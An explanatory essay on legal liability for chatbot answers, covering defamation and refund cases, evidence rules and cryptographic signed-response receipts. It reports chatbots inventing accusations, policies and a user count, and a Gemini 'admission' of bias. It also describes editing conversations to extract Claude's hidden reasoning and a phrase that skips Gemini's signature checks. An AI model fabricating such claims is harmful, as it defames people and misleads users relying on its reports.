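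People who sue over damage to their reputation don't have to show that they relied on what was said. The Munich publishers were harmed by what other people read about them, in answers the publishers hadn't asked Google for. A warning may reduce that harm if it persuades users to double-check an answer, but the publishers never agreed to accept the risk. Moffatt, by contrast, had to show that it was reasonable to believe the chatbot and that doing so had cost money.

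Customers' expectations matter most when the output is a promise. Under the agency-law doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by someone it has allowed to appear authorized, even if it never authorized them. Rivers did not rely on this doctrine, but it helps to explain why the Canadian and Chinese results seem compatible. An airline's chatbot appears to be there to explain the airline's fares, whereas a general-purpose assistant does not appear to have authority to promise 100,000 yuan of its developer's money if it gets an address wrong. On this view, the shop would probably be bound by its chatbot's promise to accept returns within 60 days, but not by its offer to pay a customer $10,000 as an apology. Special contract rules for automated systems may also affect whether a company is bound.

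The refund customer's choice of claim could decide how much she recovers. Under the rule Rivers stated, damages for misrepresentation put the customer where she would have been without the false statement. Moffatt bought the tickets because of the chatbot's answer, but the refund customer had bought her coat six weeks before she asked. Without the false answer, she would still have had the coat and no refund, so if the shop sends it back, her loss may be little more than the postage. To recover the $300, she would do better to argue that the shop had made a binding promise.

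The German injunctions work differently. The Munich court noted that it could order Google to stop without finding it at fault, and the consumer association did not have to find a patient who had chosen Aesthetify because of the false titles. Attribution is therefore easier to establish, but the company pays less at first. Air Canada's C$812.02 and Aesthetify's €260 are small sums. The threat of a fine for each repetition is more serious, particularly for a company that cannot easily guarantee its model will never repeat a claim, because the model writes a new answer every time.

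### When the model runs under another firm's name

None of these rulings decides whether a developer is responsible for a model that another business presents as its own. Google, xAI and the company in Hangzhou ran their own models under their own names. American claimants such as Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck have also sued developers over models the developers offered to the public. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the consumer association sued Aesthetify rather than the firm that built the chatbot.

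The Hamm court's reasoning suggests that a chatbot's words should be treated as the deployer's. Aesthetify ran the website, set the chatbot's limits and used it to attract patients. It made no difference that Aesthetify had hired an outside firm to build the chatbot. The shop in the refund case would be in much the same position, whichever developer had trained the model.

The Munich reasoning is harder to apply to a developer whose model reaches users through another company. The court held Google responsible because Google both offered the AI to users and influenced the algorithms. In the refund case, the shop offers the chatbot to users, while the developer has most of the influence over the algorithms. The court's concern about leaving victims without a remedy would also carry less weight, since the customer can sue the shop, though it might matter again if the shop were bankrupt or impossible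 to identify. German law can also apply to people who contribute indirectly to a violation they had the legal power to prevent. That might include a developer that knew its model was repeating the same false accusation through many customers' chatbots, though these rulings do not establish that it would.

For now, a developer in this position is more likely to face a claim from its business customer than from the public, and its contracts usually leave most of that risk with the customer. That is defensible when the shop caused the error by loading an old returns page, but less so when the model ignored a correct one, because the developer is then better placed to fix the problem. Developers have some reason to improve because shops can switch to a more reliable model, but a small shop may struggle to tell which model that is.

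### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has ruled out one version of the argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule would have barred Aesthetify's main argument. Because the law names developers as well as users, it covers a company whose model runs under another firm's name.

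The law does not create a new right to sue, so a claimant must still prove negligence, misrepresentation or some other claim. Defendants can still use other defenses and present evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm, and on the fault of other people or companies. If the refund customer sued the developer in California, the developer could not argue that the chatbot had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the shop had supplied the wrong policy, that the customer had steered the conversation, or that nobody could have foreseen such an answer.

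The foreseeability defense is close to the autonomy defense that the law forbids, because a developer might now call an unpredictable answer unforeseeable instead of autonomous. That should be hard to argue if the developer's own tests show how often the model invents policies, since a harm can be foreseeable even when the exact words are not. The other two defenses depend on what the shop and the customer added to the context.

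## What a claimant must prove, and who holds the evidence

The refund customer took part in the conversation she is suing over, so she can at least say what she typed and what answer she got. People defamed by a chatbot are often worse off, because the false answer appeared on someone else's screen. American law generally requires them to prove that the company communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to another person, and that it was at fault. Public figures must prove a higher degree of fault called actual malice, meaning the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A claim can therefore depend on the exact words, who read them, what that reader had asked, which warnings were on the screen and what the company already knew.

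### The answer about Mark Walters

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows on gun rights. In May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site on the same subject, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had filed against Washington's attorney general. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

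OpenAI first asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. The Gwinnett County court refused in January 2024, in a one-paragraph *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*. OpenAI won in May 2025 on summary judgment, in which a judge decides the case on the evidence without a trial because no important fact is in dispute.

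By then both sides had seen the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) relies on the company's logs of Riehl's two sessions, his account records, screenshots and his sworn testimony. In the first session, Riehl pasted in sections of the lawsuit and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. In the second, he gave it only a link, and one second later ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents. It produced the embezzlement story only after Riehl tried repeatedly, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling.

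The records also showed what Riehl knew. He had a copy of the lawsuit and a press release about it, and he admitted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before. He had accepted OpenAI's terms twice. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". Within an hour and a half, he had established that the story was false.

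The judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. Third, he had conceded under questioning that the answer did him no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

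Lawyers disagree about how much the first ground depended on the warnings. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), another law firm's analysis, attributes the result to OpenAI's explicit warnings that output may be inaccurate. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that few lawsuits of this kind would survive if such warnings were enough. But the judge also relied on ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, on Riehl's experience with false answers and on his disbelief of this one. A stranger deciding whether to invite Walters to give a speech might have had none of that information. The ruling is therefore weak support for the idea that a small-print warning would defeat a claim based on the stranger's chat.

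A signed receipt, in which the provider ties a request to an output at a given time, would not have changed the result. Nobody disputed what ChatGPT had written, and the full record helped OpenAI more than it helped Walters. A receipt would have mattered if OpenAI had denied producing the answer. Riehl and Walters tried to make ChatGPT repeat the error, but OpenAI told the court there was no evidence that it ever did. To counter a denial, Walters would have needed Riehl's copy. Riehl was a friend and was willing to share it, but a stranger might have refused.

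The second ground required different evidence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would invent things. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. She wanted evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters offered none. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman's blog objects that a company as large as OpenAI essentially sets its own standard. To challenge that standard, a claimant would want internal test results, known error rates and earlier complaints. OpenAI holds all of these, and a receipt for a single chat would not contain them.

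### Twenty-two answers about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him through its AI products. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) lists 22 answers, dated August 14 to October 17, 2025, that Starbuck attributes to Google's AI. Several accused him of sexual assault, including of a minor. Four placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and the last claimed he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of them were true.

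Adams did not decide whether Google defamed him. She assumed that his allegations were true, as the rules require, and wrote that she meant to "convey no agreement" with them. Delaware courts ask whether a claim could possibly succeed, while federal courts apply a stricter test, whether it is plausible. The law professor Eugene Volokh discusses Delaware's unusually permissive rules in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Google also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that either.

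Google's main objection was that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the answers. As Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters, the company told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce them and could not name "a single person who was actually misled". Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received them. He also described two unnamed people who had approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. Finally, he alleged that Google's AI had generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

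Adams accepted all of this for the purposes of the motion. She reasoned that if 2.8 million people had received something false about Starbuck, it was fair to infer that some had received the 22 answers. She acknowledged that he might struggle to prove it later. His own lawyer told her they would probably have to identify the two people and question them under oath.

Signed receipts would establish the wording and date of each answer in this case. If they included the whole context, they would also show whether Starbuck had steered the AI into its accusations. They could also show which product gave each answer. A Google spokesperson said that most of the allegations concerned Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and errors that the company had addressed in 2023, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. A Bloomberg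 report in Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), also describes the suit as one about Bard. Yet all 22 answers date from 2025, more than a year after Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini.

But if Starbuck or his lawyers obtained the 22 answers themselves, even a perfect receipt for each would prove only that the answer had reached his own side. To show that anyone else saw them, he would need another person's receipt or testimony, or Google's logs.

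Google also argued that its warnings meant no reasonable reader would believe the answers. Adams declined to consider this because the warnings were not in the complaint and nothing before her showed which users had seen which warning. She treated *Walters* as a poor guide because the Georgia judge had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence about one known reader. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement, so the claim might have survived there even with a reader as skeptical as Riehl.

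To show what Google knew, Starbuck relies mainly on two letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Neither side gave the letters to the court, so Adams had to allow that they might have identified the same falsehoods. Receipts dated after August 12 would show that the false answers continued, but not who at Google had read the letters or whether that person could have stopped the answers. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by the people responsible, not by the company in general.

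### What a chatbot's admission is worth

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike. In another reply he cites, Gemini described its own "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. Google answered that Starbuck was asking the court to disbelieve the AI's statements about him but believe its statements about Google, and suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admissions.

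Adams would not rule out that the AI counts the users it misinforms, or that it can examine its own design and report on it accurately. She called the second theory "sensational" and left it for the parties to investigate. That is a defensible way to handle an allegation before anyone has produced evidence, but the AI's admissions would be weak evidence at trial.

The figure of 2,843,917 is easier to assess. A language model answers from what it learned in training and from its context. Neither normally includes a count of what the model has told other people, and training ends before the public starts using the finished model. Gemini could have had access to a real figure only if Google had connected it to usage records, and those records would then be much better evidence than the chatbot's account of them. Otherwise, Gemini almost certainly made the number up, however precise it looks.

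Models can describe some of the tendencies that training has given them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues trained models to choose risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never labeled the choices as risk-seeking. When asked, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Some models could also identify that they had a hidden behavior, but generally could not state what triggered it. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), from Anthropic, tested something closer to introspection by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything. The best model named the concept correctly about 20% of the time.

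These results make it conceivable that Gemini had some accurate sense of a tendency to invent things about Starbuck, though a simpler explanation is that it agreed with him because he had just pointed out several inventions. They give much less support to its claim about a deliberate plan. Any such plan would have been made by people at Google, so a model could report it reliably only if it had appeared in the model's training data or instructions.

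Calling the output an "admission" also implies a legal status that it probably lacks. American evidence rules let a party use an opponent's own statements against it, including what its employees say about their work, but they define a statement as something a person asserts. Courts usually treat machine output like a breathalyzer reading and ask for evidence that the device is accurate. Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's words because a customer had reasonably relied on them, which does not show that the words were true. Starbuck's own case depends on separating liability from truth, since he wants Google held liable for statements he says are false.

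A signed receipt would prove that Gemini produced the admissions, but it could not make the figure or the motive in them more credible. If it covered the earlier turns, it would also show whether Starbuck had suggested either one himself.

### A disputed warning and a canceled contract

James Keene, an author whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Chicago. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews said, citing Wikipedia, that he was serving a life sentence without parole, and later said that the sentence was for murdering three women. His complaint says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

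Google has relied heavily on its warnings. In January 2026 it told the court that the warnings would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, according to the legal news report Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes", and that the judge found the parties disputed whether any such notice had appeared.

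A receipt could settle that dispute only if it covered the notice as well as the answer. Even then, Google's signature would establish what its servers sent, not what the reader saw. If the reader had to expand the overview to reach the notice, a record of the page's text would include the notice even though the reader may never have seen it. A screenshot is easier to fake but would show the layout. The best evidence would probably be a signed record of both the answer and the notice, along with Google's own archive of how the page looked that day.

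Keene is better placed than Starbuck on two other points. His amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, names people who he says saw the same or similar results. He also says that he complained to Google twice in May 2025, that Google apologized privately for an unknown error, and that more false overviews appeared as late as September 2026. Google has a strong reason to contest what it knew, because Keene, as a limited public figure, must prove actual malice. The complaints and the apology would matter far more than a receipt in proving what Google knew, although signed dates on the 2026 overviews would stop Google from arguing that it had fixed the problem by then.

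Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the strongest evidence of harm. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancellations late in 2024, and that former customers told them Google searches were the reason. The complaint identifies, by contract number, one customer who raised the supposed lawsuit with the company on March 5, 2025, and canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive said the claim was false.

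No court had ruled on any of this by January 2026, when a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the claim as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. A letter served with the complaint put the damage in 2024 at $24.7 million, and by June 2025 the estimate for the whole case had grown to between $110 million and $210 million.

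Wolf River also says that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. A receipt that preserved the overview and its links would help prove that, if someone had also kept copies of the linked pages. The receipt would not show why a customer canceled. For that, Wolf River needs the customers to testify, and it has to persuade a jury that they would not otherwise have canceled.

### Getting a chat into evidence

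Courts dealt with altered emails and text messages long before chatbots, and they apply the same rules to chats with them. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, the party offering a screenshot must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that party claims. This is a low bar. Usually the person who took the screenshot testifies that it shows what they saw. Details such as an account name or a reference to something only the parties knew can support the testimony. The other side can still argue that the screenshot is fake, but the jury decides how much to trust the screenshot.

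A chat export, the file of past conversations that services such as ChatGPT let users download, gets similar treatment. It has more detail than a screenshot, including dates and earlier turns, but the user can edit it. The company's own log is usually more convincing, and a claimant can ask for it once both sides can demand documents. In *Walters*, OpenAI supplied the logs itself, along with a sworn statement about Riehl's account and his acceptance of the terms.

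Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902 has let a party authenticate a computer record with a certificate from a qualified person instead of a witness's testimony. The certificate can rest on a matching hash, but a match doesn't rule out that someone altered the original before copying it. A signed receipt would be stronger evidence because the company would have signed it at the time of the conversation. Someone would still have to explain to the court whose key it was and what the signature covered.

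This suggests that receipts would matter more before trial than during it. Once a judge orders a company to produce its logs, and the company does so honestly, both sides can see the conversation. Before then, a claimant has to decide whether to sue without those logs, and in federal court has to allege enough to make the claim plausible. Benesch advises such claimants to document early that people saw the false statement, believed it and acted on it, and to notify the company. Wolf River could do that because its customers complained, but many people will never find out why they lost a job offer or a contract.

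### Conversations in someone else's account

The difficulty is greatest when the only person who could share the conversation is dead. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions that she was plotting against him. Much of what the public knew about the chats came from videos Soelberg had posted of himself scrolling through them. The estate complained that OpenAI had refused to provide the full history. In its statement, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address this complaint.

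Signed receipts would not have given the estate that history, because they would have been in Soelberg's account and his mother was not a party to the conversations. They could have authenticated whatever he posted, and a receipt that recorded its place in a longer conversation could have shown how much was missing. The estate would still have needed OpenAI to release the rest, voluntarily or under a court order. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to be careful with a dead user's private conversations, but it was also the defendant, and it alone knew whether the missing chats helped or hurt its case.

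Logs that a court has obtained can also stay hidden from the public. In *Walters*, the judge sealed part of the record in November 2024. A law clinic at New York University that was not involved in the case asked her to unseal it, and neither Walters nor OpenAI objected. Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) found that no one had shown harm to anyone's privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest. Had the clinic not asked, the public would have had to judge the ruling without seeing some of the evidence behind it.

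A person defamed in strangers' chats therefore needs a way to find out that the chats exist, which a receipt does not provide. Google or OpenAI could in principle search its logs for a name and report how many users had received a particular accusation, without identifying them. That would be a far better answer to Starbuck's question than the one he got from Gemini. But the company would need to have kept the conversations, and the person asking would have to trust the company's search of its own records.

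## How a signed response works

A signed response is an ordinary reply that comes with a signed record of the exchange. Suppose the shop in the refund case had issued one every time its chatbot answered. The customer asked, "Can I still return the coat I bought in the sale six weeks ago?" and the chatbot replied, "Yes, you can have a full refund within 60 days."

### From question to receipt

The shop's software first puts the question and the reply into a standard form. Programs usually exchange messages in JSON, a format made of labeled fields, and two programs can write the same message differently. One might put the model's name before the question, or add spaces between fields. These differences would change the hash, so a faithful copy could fail the check. The standard form fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and how numbers are written, but it doesn't change the text itself.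 The customer needs to keep the original file, because if she pastes the reply into an email and the email program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, her copy will no longer match.

The software then hashes the question and the reply separately. Most current designs use SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes however long the text is. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

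Next, the software writes a short record containing the two hashes, the model's name, the time and a reference number. It signs this record with the shop's secret key and sends both the record and the signature with the reply. The record contains hashes instead of the conversation, so the customer can show it to someone without revealing what she wrote, although a short message may be easy to guess. She has to keep the conversation herself, since nobody can recover the words from a hash.

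To check the receipt, her lawyer hashes her copy of the question and reply, compares the results with the hashes in the record, and uses the shop's public key to check the signature. If she had missed the 60 days and changed the reply to "90 days", its hash would not match the one in the record. She could put the new hash into the record, but then the signature check would fail, because the shop signed the original record.

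The lawyer also has to know that the public key belongs to the shop. Web browsers solve the same problem when they connect to a bank by using certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular web address. AI companies could reuse this system. A developer could keep one master key, use it to certify a separate key for each model, and publish those keys at addresses under its own domain name. The lawyer's software would follow the certificates up to the master key, confirm that they named the right company and model, and then check the signature. Widely used software already does this for websites. The lawyer would still have to take the developer's word that it had run the model named in the certificate.

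Several people have submitted draft receipt formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. In *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, Chueayen (2026) proposes a deliberately small receipt that people can check offline, without trusting the issuer's computers. The customer could therefore check her receipt even if the shop had shut down its chatbot, as long as she had saved the public key.

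### When the shop stands between the customer and the model

The shop's server adds its system prompt to the customer's question before sending both to the developer. The developer could sign the request it received and the response it returned, but the customer could not check the hash of the request because they have never seen the system prompt.

*AEX*, a protocol that Yongjie Guan of Zhejiang University of Technology published in March 2026, addresses this problem. Its signed record contains two commitments, which are hashes that fix some data without revealing it. For a reply that arrives all at once, they are roughly:

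`request_commit = SHA-256(label || standard form of request, binding mode and nonce)`

`output_commit = SHA-256(label || standard form of output)`

The symbol || means joining the items end to end. The labels differ, so nobody can pass off the hash of a request as the hash of an output. The customer's software can add a random value, called the nonce, which makes a short question harder to guess from its hash.

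Some parts of a request change on the way for innocent reasons. The shop's server might add a tracking number, for example. The software that sends the request therefore chooses one of three binding modes, which determine how much of it the commitment covers:

- `full` covers the whole request.
- `top_level_exclude` covers everything except the main fields that the sender lists, such as the tracking number.
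- `top_level_include` covers only the main fields that the sender lists, such as the messages and the model's name. It also records which of those fields were absent, so that nobody can quietly add one later.

The shop would make this choice, not the customer, because it wrote the chat page. It might leave out whatever it preferred not to have on record. The customer's lawyer would at least find out which fields were missing, because nobody can recompute the commitment without knowing the mode and the list.

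When the shop adds its system prompt, it signs a receipt linking the hash of the original request to the hash of the new one. The developer then signs a final record that ties both hashes to the output. The customer still cannot read the system prompt, but the shop can no longer replace it. If a court orders the shop to produce the prompt, an expert can rebuild the full request, hash it, and check whether the hash matches that of the request the developer answered. A shop that had told its chatbot never to refuse a return could not pass off a stricter version as the original, provided the binding mode covered the field containing the prompt.

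The shop may also alter the reply, perhaps to remove a phone number. In that case, the developer signs a hash of the original output, and the shop signs a receipt linking that hash to the version the customer saw. If the model wrote "30 days" and the shop's software changed it to "60 days", the receipt would show that the shop had altered the reply. The hashes would not reveal what the change was or whether it was reasonable, so someone would still have to produce the original text.

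### Replies that arrive in pieces

Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time. If the provider signed only the finished text, a customer whose connection dropped halfway would have nothing to check. *AEX* therefore links the pieces in a chain of hashes. The program computes the first link, `chain_0`, from the hash of the customer's request and the hash of the request after any changes. It then gives each piece its own hash, `H_i`, computed from the piece and its position, and adds it to the chain:

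`chain_i = SHA-256(chain_{i-1} || H_i)`

The last link is the output commitment, which the provider signs.

Suppose the chatbot's reply had instead arrived in four pieces: "Yes, you can have", "a full refund", "within 60 days,", "except on sale items." The last piece would rule out the customer's refund, since she bought her coat on sale. If she deleted it, her chain would end at `chain_3`, but the provider's final signature covers `chain_4`. If she changed the third piece to "within 90 days," `chain_3` and `chain_4` would both change. She also couldn't attach the reply to another question, because the chain starts from the question she asked.

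The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. If the connection failed after the third piece, a checkpoint there would prove that the customer had received those words in that order. A judge could tell from the missing final signature that more might have followed, which protects the shop. Checkpoints work only if the shop passes on the developer's text unchanged. If the shop rewrites the reply, the customer's software can't verify anything until the end.

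Signing and checking a response take very little time. Guan tested a prototype on one computer with a simulated model, running each of five scenarios 20 times, and all 100 runs passed verification. Checking took a median of about 0.5 milliseconds for a simple reply and 1.5 milliseconds for a streamed reply that a server had altered on the way. The whole exchange for the simple reply took 2.3 milliseconds, so signing added no more than that. The test involved no real model, long-distance network or heavy traffic, so the process could take longer at a large company. But real models often take seconds to answer, so a few extra milliseconds would be hard to notice.

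*AEX* does not prove that a response is true, which hidden prompts or exact model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produced it, or whether the system looked up private documents or followed unseen policy instructions. Most of these gaps matter little to the refund customer, who needs to prove what the shop promised, not whether the promise matched its policy. But if the company that signs the record is lying, a valid signature proves only that the company signed it.

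### Backdated and missing records

A signature does not prove when it was made, because the shop's own computer writes the time in the record. In March, the shop could sign a record dated the previous November in which its chatbot correctly told the customer about the 30-day limit. It could also hand over signed records of all her conversations except the one that mattered. Her own receipt would expose either trick, but if she had lost it, she would have little evidence.

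*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft that expired in October, includes two partial remedies. First, the provider numbers each signed response in sequence. A gap then suggests a missing record, and a repeated number suggests a substitution, but only someone who can see the whole sequence would notice. Second, the draft proposes using an independent time-stamping service, which receives a hash, adds the time and signs both without seeing the text. The shop would then need the service's cooperation to backdate a record.

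An AI provider could go further by putting the hash of every receipt in an append-only public log, a list that its operator can add to but cannot edit without outsiders noticing. Web browsers already rely on such logs to help catch certificates issued to the wrong party.

The log arranges these hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. A program hashes the receipt hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any receipt would change the root. The provider might publish a new root every hour, and outside organizations would keep copies.

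To prove that the log includes her receipt, the customer needs one neighboring hash from each level of the tree. In a log of eight receipts, she needs three: the hash of the receipt next to hers, the hash covering the next pair, and the hash covering the other four. Her software combines these with her own receipt's hash, and the result should match the published root. Each additional level doubles the number of receipts the tree can hold. Thirty levels hold about 1.07 billion, so proving membership among a billion receipts takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 960 bytes, about the size of a short email.

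This makes backdating much harder. A record the shop invents in March cannot be in a tree whose root other people saved in November. The shop could backdate a record by at most the time between two roots, an hour in this example. Another short proof lets outsiders confirm that each new tree contains everything in the previous one, in the same order.

The provider could still keep a conversation out of the log from the start. The customer's software can guard against that by treating a receipt as incomplete until it comes with proof that the log includes it. The provider could also show the customer one root and everyone else another, so someone independent has to compare the roots that different people receive.

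Once the log includes a conversation, the provider cannot leave it out of a search without being detected. That would help people like Robby Starbuck, who need to know what a chatbot told strangers about them. An auditor could require Google to produce the conversation for every log entry from a given month, then search those conversations for his name. If Google had deleted some of them, the auditor could not read them but would know how many were missing.

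The current proposals make little use of this idea. Sharif uses Merkle trees for training data and model weights, but not for responses. *AIR v1* (2026), another IETF draft, defines one receipt for each response and leaves public logs to later versions.

### Stolen and retired keys

If someone steals the shop's secret key, they can sign promises that the chatbot never made. No mathematical test can distinguish the forged promises from real ones, because the thief uses the same key and the same method as the shop.

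Companies can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys often. Sharif proposes three levels of keys. A root key lasts for years, stays in tamper-resistant hardware and certifies a key for each family of models. Each family's key lasts for months and certifies the keys that sign individual responses. Those signing keys last for days or weeks, and someone who stole one could forge responses only from the period when it was in use.

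But changing keys often can make old receipts harder to check. Under Sharif's draft, the company should keep a retired key on its public list for 30 days and then move it to its own archive. A customer who sued a year later would have to ask the company she was suing for the key she needed to verify her receipt. She would do better to save the key and its certificate with the receipt, and companies could help by keeping old keys at permanent, dated addresses. The draft also recommends rejecting a response if its timestamp is more than five minutes off. That rule makes sense for software that checks responses as they arrive, but it would reject every receipt presented in court.

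The draft's rule for stolen keys is even harsher. Once a company revokes a key as stolen, everyone must reject whatever that key signed, including genuine receipts from before the theft. A company that regretted its chatbot's recent promises could void them all by declaring the key stolen.

Public logs and independent time-stamps allow a fairer rule, under which people reject only the receipts that first appeared after the key was stolen. The company might then falsely claim an earlier theft, but it would have to explain why it kept using the key after that date.

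### When a signature scheme ages

A signature scheme can also fail for all its users at once. Sharif's draft uses ECDSA and *AEX* uses Ed25519. Both schemes rely on the mathematics of elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break them. Sharif acknowledges this and expects later versions to support ML-DSA, one of NIST's newer standards.

The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published in December 2026 names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect either scheme. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, but they now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems switching sooner. Three days earlier, eight companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had endorsed the US government's call for everyone to switch as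 soon as possible, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A developer that started issuing receipts now would have good reason to use the newer standards from the start.

A new signature scheme can have weaknesses of its own. With a model's help, an Anthropic researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack affects no system now in use. It might have affected many if companies had adopted HAWK before anyone found the weakness.

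Suppose that in 2035 someone finds a way to calculate secret keys from public ones in the scheme the shop used in 2026. Anyone with this method could then sign records as the shop, and those records would pass every check. Even though nobody had stolen its key, the shop could disown the customer's genuine old receipt by calling it a recent forgery, and no test of the signature could prove otherwise.

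She could still rely on the receipt if she could show that it existed before the signature scheme failed. An independent time-stamp would show this, as long as the time-stamping service had not used the same scheme. An old root from a public log would also work if enough people had kept copies, because the log's tree depends on its hash method, and a way to forge signatures does not by itself let anyone find two records with the same hash. People who need records to last for decades can also add a new time-stamp under a newer scheme before the old one becomes unsafe.

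The parties might disagree about when the scheme failed. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they found "have always existed", and they are withholding exactly when they found them. A company could argue that someone else had found the same weakness years earlier, before the time-stamp. In a dispute over a $300 coat, a judge would probably find it absurd to claim that someone had used a secret mathematical breakthrough to forge a refund promise. The argument would be harder to dismiss if the record concerned a billion-dollar contract or a foreign government.

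### What companies already sign

Anthropic and Google already attach what they call signatures to some of their models' output, but only for their own use. Anthropic's Claude models usually reason in text before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the company returns this reasoning to business customers as a "thinking block", with the full text encrypted in a field called "signature". Customers cannot read that field, and any readable version they receive is a summary by a different model. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers use the signature to verify that Claude produced the reasoning.

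Anthropic has since extended this check to the conversation before the block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its servers compare the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with those that produced the reasoning, and return an error if they do not match. The check covers all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced it to stop other companies from copying its models. A user could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block, and someone could then train another model on that reasoning.

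Anthropic's servers can therefore already detect whether someone has changed "60 days" to "90 days" in an earlier turn, but this would not help the refund customer much. The check covers only what came before the reasoning, so the latest reply is unprotected until the conversation continues. On Fable 5.2 and three other models, only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it, and here the account would belong to the shop. She would also have to rely on Anthropic's servers for the result, even if Anthropic were the company denying the output.

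Google has a similar feature for its Gemini models. *Thought signatures* describes encrypted copies of a model's reasoning, which let the model continue that reasoning after using another program, such as a flight search. Gemini 3 models return an error if a required signature is missing. But a business can skip the check by inserting a set phrase, which Google allows as a last resort for conversations that began on another model. So the fact that Google's servers accepted a conversation would not prove that Gemini wrote all of it.

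No major developer was signing its answers for outsiders to check in March 2026, but some smaller providers now do. Phala runs models inside secure hardware that can issue a statement confirming what software it is running. In the older of its two formats, Phala signs a line of text containing the hashes of the request and response. To check a receipt in the newer format, a user verifies the hardware's statement and the receipt's signature, then compares the hashes with the exact data sent and received. Phala tells users to fetch each receipt with the same login credentials they used to make the request, so if the shop used Phala, the customer would need the shop to fetch her receipt.

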